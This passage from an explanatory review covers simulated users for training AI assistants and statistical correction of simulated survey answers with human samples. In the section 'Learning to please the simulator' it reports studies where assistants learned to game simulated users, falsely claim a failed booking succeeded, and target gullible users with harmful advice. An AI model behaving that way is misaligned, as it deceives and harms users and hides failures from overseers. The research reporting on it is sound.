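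The simplest simulated user was a role-playing model prompted to be vague, save effort and make occasional mistakes. The second opened each conversation with a real user's first message and role-played the rest. The third did the same with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also opened with a real message, but it was fine-tuned on real user messages from WildChat, much like UserLM.

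In the test with people, 283 participants on Prolific wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simple role-play, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
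| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with simple role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People detected no improvement from training with the role-playing model, although it had raised the assistant's average grade from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulated user. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped, but people still preferred the starting assistant in about 42% of choices. Participants often called the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more personal and natural, and tended to prefer the other assistants when they wanted something short.

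This comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator also had real opening messages, unlike the simple role-player. The team's other main test, WildBench, compared all four versions. It uses 1,024 real conversations that WildChat's publishers held back. Each assistant writes the next reply, and language models check it against about 11 requirements. The assistant that meets more of them wins, and a tie counts as half a win. The judges were different from those used in training, so an assistant could not win merely by learning the training judges' preferences.

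| Opponent | Simple role-play | Real opening message | Real opening and personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Simple role-play | – | 55.2% | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Real opening message | – | – | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Real opening and personas | – | – | – | 58.5% |
| Requirements met | 53.6% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 61.5% |

Each column shows how often the assistant trained with that simulator beat the opponent on the left, with a margin of error of just under 3 points. The starting assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Real opening messages helped, but the further gain from personas was small enough that it could be due to chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with real openings 60.0% of the time, which shows that the later messages matter too. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator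 because both draw on users of the same chat service. The Prolific participants were a different group, which makes the agreement between the two tests more convincing.

Using a larger model as the simulator improved results only when the simulator was fine-tuned. When the team used newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to role-play the personas, the resulting assistants beat the starting assistant in 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons, close to the original 61.3%. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Going from 7 to 14 billion made no clear difference, so the evidence that scale helps comes mostly from the largest model. A plausible explanation is that larger models imitate the logs more closely when fine-tuned on them, but only become more fluent when they role-play.

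The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play also depended on the task. It was 12.9 percentage points of requirements met in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in maths and coding. Success in those two depends mostly on finding the right answer, and practice in conversation does little to improve that. The shop's refunds fall somewhere in between, because each has a correct outcome but the assistant must get the facts from the customer.

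### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also ran a test like Schatzmann's, pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One simulator was fine-tuned on newer WildChat conversations, in which people had talked to different assistants.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Simple role-play | Real opening message | Real opening and personas | Fine-tuned |
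|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants looked equally good when tested with the role-playing user. Those trained on role-play fell behind when tested with the fine-tuned users, and their gap to the best assistant widened as conversations got longer. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did best in every comparison, including those with simulated users that weren't part of its training.

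The team suggests such tests as a cheap substitute for a study with people. The tests did identify the best assistant, but they also scored the one trained with simple role-play about 12 points above the starting assistant, an improvement that people did not notice. This may be partly because the test used the same judges that had graded the assistants in training.

The experiment has other limits. The assistants had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, which may already cope with awkward users and so have less to gain. All the conversations were in English, and people judged only writing tasks. Each combination of assistant and simulator was trained only once, so the margins of error don't include random variation between training runs. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant three times with identical settings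 and got success rates that differed by up to 6.1 points.

### When role-playing was enough

Training with a role-playing model has worked with people in at least one large test. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that would ask about a user's wishes before writing a long answer. Ordinary training grades each reply by itself, so a question scores badly because it solves nothing yet. Their method instead has GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and then grades the whole conversation with

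R = S − min(λ × n, 1) + L.

S measures success at the task, n is the amount of text the user had to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and L is a judge's score for how engaging the conversation was. A reply's reward is the average of R over its simulated continuations. A question that prevents a wrong draft can therefore receive a higher reward than the draft. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

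The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on documents, programming and maths. 201 crowd workers then wrote a document with the trained model, the original, or the original instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It cut the time by 15.6% compared with the instructed model, which one participant criticised for repeatedly asking the same questions. The trained model had a milder form of this fault, since a participant complained of having to repeat information.

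Suh and colleagues took their role-playing prompt and much of their study design from Wu and colleagues, but found no benefit from role-play. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, trained it on specific tasks including document writing, and rewarded brevity and engagement directly, and these differences could explain the conflicting results. An assistant may be able to learn to ask questions before writing even if the simulated user it trains with is unrealistic in most other respects. But Wu and colleagues didn't compare other simulators, so a fine-tuned one might have produced a still better assistant.

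### Resemblance and usefulness

The success of fine-tuned simulators seems to conflict with the tests on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8b only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below the best general-purpose models. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also averaged 4.8 names, order numbers and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

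Much of the conflict probably comes from the setting. UserLM was trained to pursue a goal summarised in about a sentence, while a τ-bench customer has to follow long instructions exactly. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. Assistants succeeded less often with the specialised simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complex instructions, not to greater realism. The simulators also differ, since the one used in training was larger than UserLM-8b, always opened with a real message, and had a safeguard against repeating itself.

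A simulated user can also score high on resemblance to people without being useful for training, because the index averages many features of users' behaviour, while training depends on the reactions that change what the assistant should do. For example, one simulated customer might match people in message length, tone and politeness but never object to a mistake, while another writes far too formally but objects as often as people do. The first might well score higher on the index, but training with the second would teach the assistant to correct its mistakes. Similarly, domain randomisation succeeded in training robots on images that looked nothing like photographs.

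A simulator can do well on both measures. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one with 9 billion parameters on 21.2 million examples from human conversations. They added 2,155 conversations in which users had noted why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They also rewarded the simulator for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in those notes and messages, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. It scored higher on the User-Sim Index than the leading general-purpose models they compared it with. Assistants trained with it averaged 29.5 points over eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. The result is promising but incomplete, because no people took part in this comparison, and the role-play-trained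 assistant in Suh and colleagues' study also improved with unfamiliar simulators but not with people.

Making the simulated user harder to deal with is not enough to train a better assistant. Bao and colleagues kept the same simulated user but replaced each sentence of its replies with "[inaudible]" 40% of the time. On booking tasks with garbled replies, an assistant trained on complete replies succeeded 74.6% of the time, and one trained on garbled replies 74.8%. On retail tasks, the figures were 41.2% and 39.2%. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask a question after a gap roughly five times as often, but hardly changed its success rate.

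The team suspected that GRPO gave the assistant too little information about which messages had helped. They modified the method so that the assistant keeps private notes on what the task requires and what is still missing, and the program compares messages from different conversations that had reached the same point. After training on garbled replies with this method, the assistant succeeded in 81.5% of the garbled booking conversations, compared with 74.8% under the original method. A smaller assistant improved from 72.0% to 76.8%. These gains are about as large as the differences between repeated runs, so they need confirming. Random gaps also imitate people poorly, because people tend to leave out what they think is obvious or embarrassing.

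### Learning to please the simulator

Simulator overfitting, which made robots slide along virtual walls, also occurs in conversation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared assistants trained with the same simulated user at a low and a high temperature. With the predictable, low-temperature user, rewards rose faster and higher but the assistant became worse at the tasks, so a developer who looked only at rewards would have chosen the worse assistant. The assistant could learn which phrases drew extra hints or favourable answers from that user.

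The danger is greater when the simulated user also supplies the reward, because an assistant can earn a good rating by helping the user or by only appearing to help. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), for example, simulated users with different preferences give feedback on the quality of the interaction.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to favour the replies that simulated users liked. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage users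 who wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often real users would do so. In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users would approve of harmful advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful advice while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Training can produce this behaviour without a plan to deceive, because it strengthens whatever reply earned approval in a given context, and here the context included signs of who would approve. If 2% of users are affected, a random test of 100 conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

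The team's remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. The shop has a stronger defence for refunds, because a program can check the database and withhold the reward when the assistant falsely claims to have issued one, but no such check exists for whether advice was good or a customer felt respected.

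Fine-tuned simulators can be exploited too. As training changes the assistant, it may steer conversations into situations that never occurred in the logs, where the simulator has learned little about how people respond. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few replies, so that fewer errors build up. But an assistant trained with only one or two simulated replies at a time may never learn that asking a question now can save the user an hour later.

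## Using small human samples to check and correct simulated data

The shop can measure its simulator's error by asking a few hundred real customers and their simulated counterparts the same question, then comparing the answers. Simulating more customers wouldn't reveal this error. The shop can then subtract the error from a much larger set of simulated answers.

### Subtracting the average error

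Suppose the shop wants to know how willing its American customers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to let an automated assistant handle a refund. It surveys 400 customers chosen at random, and a language model predicts every customer's answer from their age, location and past orders. For the 40,000 customers outside the survey, the predictions average 60. For the 400 in the survey, the predictions average 61 and the real answers average 48. The predictions are about 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 13 = 47.

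Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, write the estimate as

(1/N) × Σ f(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)],

where f(x) is the predicted answer of a person with attributes x, and y is a real answer. The first sum covers the N people with predictions only, and the second covers the n people who also answered. If the model is 13 points too high on average, the first part is 13 points too high and the second 13 points too low, so the bias cancels.

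A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

Predictions are easy to generate, so N can be large enough to make the first part negligible. The second part depends on the number of real people, and it is smaller than the variance of an ordinary survey only if the model's errors vary less than the answers do. Suppose the predictions and the real answers both have standard deviation σ and correlate at ρ. The errors then have a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ². At ρ = 0.2, roughly the average for digital twins in the mega-study, the variance is 1.6σ². The shop's estimate from 400 answers and the model would be only as precise as one from 250 answers without it, so the shop would do better to use the 400 answers alone.

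Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a tuned version that avoids this loss. It starts from the average real answer, ȳ, and adjusts it by

λ × (B − A),

where A is the average prediction for the people who answered and B is the average for everyone else. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. If τ is the standard deviation of the predictions and N is very large, the variance is

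(σ² − 2λρστ + λ²τ²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ/τ, where it equals

(1 − ρ²) × σ²/n,

or (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the human sample alone. In the example, λ would be 0.2 and the estimate 48 + 0.2 × (60 − 61) = 47.8. The weaker the predictions, the closer the estimate stays to the real answers.

The effective sample size, the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate without the simulator, is therefore n/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.2, a thousand people count as about 1,040. At ρ = 0.555, which the twins reached on one of their best outcomes, they count as about 1,445. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71. Because only the correlation matters, a simulator that gives everyone the same sensible answer adds nothing, and one that is always exactly one point too low is as useful as a perfectly accurate one.

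Without a correction, the twins' average error is 0.352 standard deviations. Even a million twins would therefore be only as informative as about eight real people (1/0.352²), which Peng and colleagues round to ten.

The correction saves little money at such low correlations. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses example prices of $5 for a human answer and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, the 40 extra people would cost $200, and the 11,000 predictions needed to replace most of them would cost $110. The mega-study's twins also required each person they represented to answer more than two hours of questions, and the shop has no comparable data on its 40,000 customers.

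### Gains in real surveys

Wei and Zhu measured how much the method adds to two large US surveys. They predicted 37 opinions from the General Social Survey and 46 health outcomes from the National Health Interview Survey. For each benchmark, the people for whom they had only predictions came from more than three million census-survey records, which list attributes such as age, education, occupation and income. The predictions came either from language models or from standard programs trained on earlier rounds of the same survey.

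| Average gain in effective sample size | Health outcomes | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs trained on earlier rounds | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The gains reached about 35% for self-rated health and physical limitations, which depend heavily on age and income. They were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women of the same age and education, because a prediction can track the overall answer well but provide little information about that difference.

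Language models have an advantage when there are no earlier answers to a question to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers at 0.44. A standard program reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini. The shop's question about refunds also has no earlier answers, but people have written far more about their health than about automated refunds.

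Other applications have had similar results. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed the method for experiments, treating human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, reports a gain of about 15% from adding 10,000 simulated answers to 100 human ones in a US survey of what people eat. The gain is limited partly because people who are described identically to the model eat very differently. Among white women in their late sixties of similar weight and with no special diet, daily intake ranged from roughly 500 to 2,500 kilocalories.

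Van Loon and Kanopka's software can tune λ separately for each group in an experiment, since the model may predict one group's answers better than the other's. It can also have the model predict each person's answer under both treatments, which helps when the two predictions are positively correlated. In their example, a $5,000 budget buys either 1,000 human answers or 970 human answers plus predictions for 7,500 other people. The second option gives estimates as precise as those from about 1,900 human answers alone. But they generated the example's data themselves, with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and answers, far above what the mega-study found. They recommend measuring the real correlation in a small pilot study before dividing the budget.

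Hullman and colleagues object that once researchers have enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably, they may already have enough to answer their original question. The method is most useful when a study needs high precision and each extra participant is expensive.

### How many people a model is worth

A shop may have human answers to many old survey questions but none to a new one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* presents a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use for the new question. For each old question, the method calculates an ordinary confidence interval from k simulated answers and widens it by a fixed factor. With k = 5, the interval is wide and usually contains the real human average, but with k = 5,000 it is narrow and often misses because it closes in on the simulator's biased average. The method picks the largest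 k at which the intervals still contain the real average often enough, and uses that many simulated answers for the new question.

Dividing k by the widening factor estimates how many people the model is worth. The paper compares the model to a call centre with a fixed staff drawn at random from the public, where repeated calls can reveal only what those employees think. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o scored highest of eight models, at about 58 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

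The guarantee assumes that the old and new questions are drawn at random from the same pool. It applies to the average question in that pool, so the interval for one particular question may be badly wrong. The guaranteed coverage also falls below the nominal level when there are few old questions. The opinion experiments used 231, which guarantees about 86% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, though coverage in tests was close to or above the target.

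### What the correction requires

Most importantly, the human sample must come from the population of interest. The correction removes the model's average error among the people who answered, so it is accurate only if the model has the same average error among the people the estimate is about. Suppose the shop applies the American correction of −13 points to simulated Japanese customers, who average 65. If real Japanese customers would average 60, the simulation was 5 points too high, and the "corrected" figure of 52 is 8 points too low. The American correction improves the estimate only if the simulation overstates the Japanese average by more than 6.5 points, half the American error. The confidence interval would not account for this error, because it reflects only chance variation among Americans.

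A correction estimated from one group can fail for another, even within one country. In the τ-bench study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers predicted the assistant's success with speakers of Standard American English almost exactly. A correction based on that group would have been close to zero and would have left an error of more than ten points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

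The shop can reweight a human sample that contains every relevant group but in the wrong proportions. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for convenience samples, such as students or online volunteers, that combines weights with a model of people's answers and remains valid if either is correct. The shop can also deliberately survey some groups more heavily. Gligorić recommends questioning more people where the model is least confident. The shop must then know each person's chance of selection and give people with a higher chance proportionately less weight.

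Prediction-powered inference does not correct for bias in who answers the survey. If impatient customers ignore the questionnaire, the corrected estimate leaves them out too. The correction can also be unreliable for small groups. If only six of the 400 respondents are over 80, the average prediction error for that group is mostly noise, and a correction based on it may make the estimate worse.

Sometimes nobody can supply the human answers. The shop can survey Japanese shoppers today about automated assistants and pay some of them to try a prototype, but it cannot yet survey customers during next December's rush or people who have used the assistant for a year. With n = 0, the correction term has no data, and only the uncorrected simulation remains. Researchers can still use what they know about how the new situation resembles older ones, but they have to defend that knowledge separately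 because they cannot test it with the formula.

### Carrying a correction over to new questions

Many studies show that a model matches people on some tasks and then use it on related ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that two conditions must hold before simulated answers can simply replace human ones. One is that the model must not have seen the test tasks in training. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which compared predictions on new scenarios.

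The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. Suppose the model's predictions are 3 points too high for the shop's older customers and 3 points too low for its younger ones. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel out in the overall average, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 6 points. Estimates can be distorted even when a model is highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression based on its labels had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

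A correction transfers more safely to untested questions when researchers define the whole set of questions in advance and sample from it at random. For example, the shop could combine ten products, four kinds of complaint and five refund rules into 200 scenarios, then have people respond to 50 chosen at random. The average error on those 50 is a fair estimate of the average error on all 200, even if the model has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't cover new kinds of complaint, because they are outside the original set. Similarly, in the simulated polls by Morris and colleagues, a correction learned from questions on presidential approval would have done little to reduce the much larger error on the strike in Venezuela.

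### Checking simulated users against people

Developers can check simulated customers in several ways when they test an AI assistant on whole conversations. The cheapest is to compare the simulated conversations with human ones that the shop set aside before building the simulator. The shop should set aside all of a customer's conversations, because using some of them to build the simulator would make it look better than it is. This check reveals response errors such as excessive politeness or overlong messages, but it misses reactions to the new assistant and groups absent from the logs.

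A more informative check has people repeat some of the simulated tests, as Zhou and colleagues did on τ-bench. They measured each task's difficulty by the assistant's average success rate across all the simulators. Comparing results at each level of difficulty can reveal a simulator that makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard, which can still produce the right total. Using several groups of people shows how much results differ by chance. The groups' success rates differed from one another by an average of 8.1 percentage points, only slightly less than GPT-4o's 9.6-point gap from people.

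The shop can correct its score with the same formula it used for survey answers. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and people then carry out 200 of these tasks, chosen at random. If the assistant succeeds in 77% of those 200 in simulation but only 64% with people, the gap is 13 points and the corrected score is 78 − 13 = 65%. Its margin of error is about 7 points, roughly what the 200 human conversations would give alone. A sample this small can miss rare failures. Even if none of the 200 conversations contains a dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The participants are also paid testers playing a role, so the corrected score reflects how the assistant performs with them and not necessarily with customers.

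Running the same test with several simulators can reveal errors, because if the results disagree, at least one simulator must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may share the same errors. If five simulators have equally large errors that correlate at 0.8, averaging their results reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with a role-playing simulated user. The assistants also improved with unfamiliar simulators, but people noticed no improvement. Negative controls, which ask simulated people about traits the treatment shouldn't affect, can reveal that two simulated groups differ, but they can't show that either group resembles real people.

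Staged release is the first check that involves the deployment population itself. The shop could send 1% of its Japanese customers to the assistant, let employees take over when a conversation goes wrong, and expand only if the results are good. It should choose those customers at random, since volunteers probably like new technology more than most customers do. If it also keeps sending a random group to human employees, it can distinguish the assistant's effect from that of a busy season. The shop can then correct its simulations with these first conversations, which are the human sample it lacked before launch.

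Early monitoring can expose coverage errors, such as the omission of customers who mix two languages, and reactions that no simulator produced. But a problem that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500 conversations. Monitoring also misses harm that customers do not notice or report, and habits that develop over months. It finds problems only after they have affected some customers, so staged release is a poor first test for an assistant that gives medical advice.

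### Trying prompts until the results fit

Developers can vary a simulation's model, temperature, personas and wording. Five models, four temperatures and ten prompts give 200 combinations. If 20 useless combinations each had an independent 5% chance of matching the human results by luck, the chance that at least one matched would be 64%. A developer who reported only that one would appear to have a validated simulator.

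The same mistake can make prediction-powered inference fail. In the extreme case, a developer adjusts the model until it reproduces all 400 survey answers exactly. The average error for those people is then zero, so the formula makes no correction, even if the model's estimates are still 13 points too high for everyone else. Developers therefore need separate data for choosing the simulator and for measuring its error. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used one part of its scenarios to find the best combination of prompts and the other to estimate accuracy. When data are scarce, researchers can use cross-fitting, in which they tune on one half of the human sample, correct with the other half, and then swap the halves.

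Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a statistical method. Van Loon and Kanopka's software can apply seven estimators to the same data with one command. In their example, where the true effect is 0.3, the estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50. Every confidence interval contains the true effect, but some also include zero. A researcher who picked an estimator after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to report a significant effect. Researchers can prevent this by using pilot data to choose the estimator and registering the choice in advance.

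### Professional guidance

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), some of whom had introduced silicon sampling two years earlier, proposed guidelines in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* for deciding when a language model has succeeded or failed at a research task. In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, published more detailed guidance. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) see "particularly serious validity and disclosure risks" in using simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilot studies or exploratory checks.

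They recommend judging each use of AI by four criteria: whether it measures the intended thing, how well it does so, whether the results hold when the prompt or model changes, and whether repeated runs agree. They set no universal pass mark. They also warn against assuming that good performance will carry over to other tasks or into the future, and against relying only on language models to evaluate language models. Researchers should disclose what they used AI for, how many humans responded, and how people checked the results.

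Simulations can be unreliable even for pilot studies. Hullman and colleagues report that in the replication project by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose the shop has 100 ideas for improving its assistant, of which 10 work. At those rates, a simulated pilot would approve about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 useless ones, so about one approved idea in ten would work, roughly the same share as before the pilot. These are the highest rates among the models tested, so another model might screen better, but the shop would need human results to find out.

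AAPOR (2026) also proposed changes to its code of ethics in April 2026. Silicon samples and digital twins would not count as research participants, and researchers would have to identify any AI-generated cases, explain how they made them, and report the number of human responses behind each estimate. In a draft circulated in March, AAPOR (2026) had reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. The April summary bars these words for AI-generated data "alone", so researchers could still use "survey" for a human sample corrected with simulated answers.
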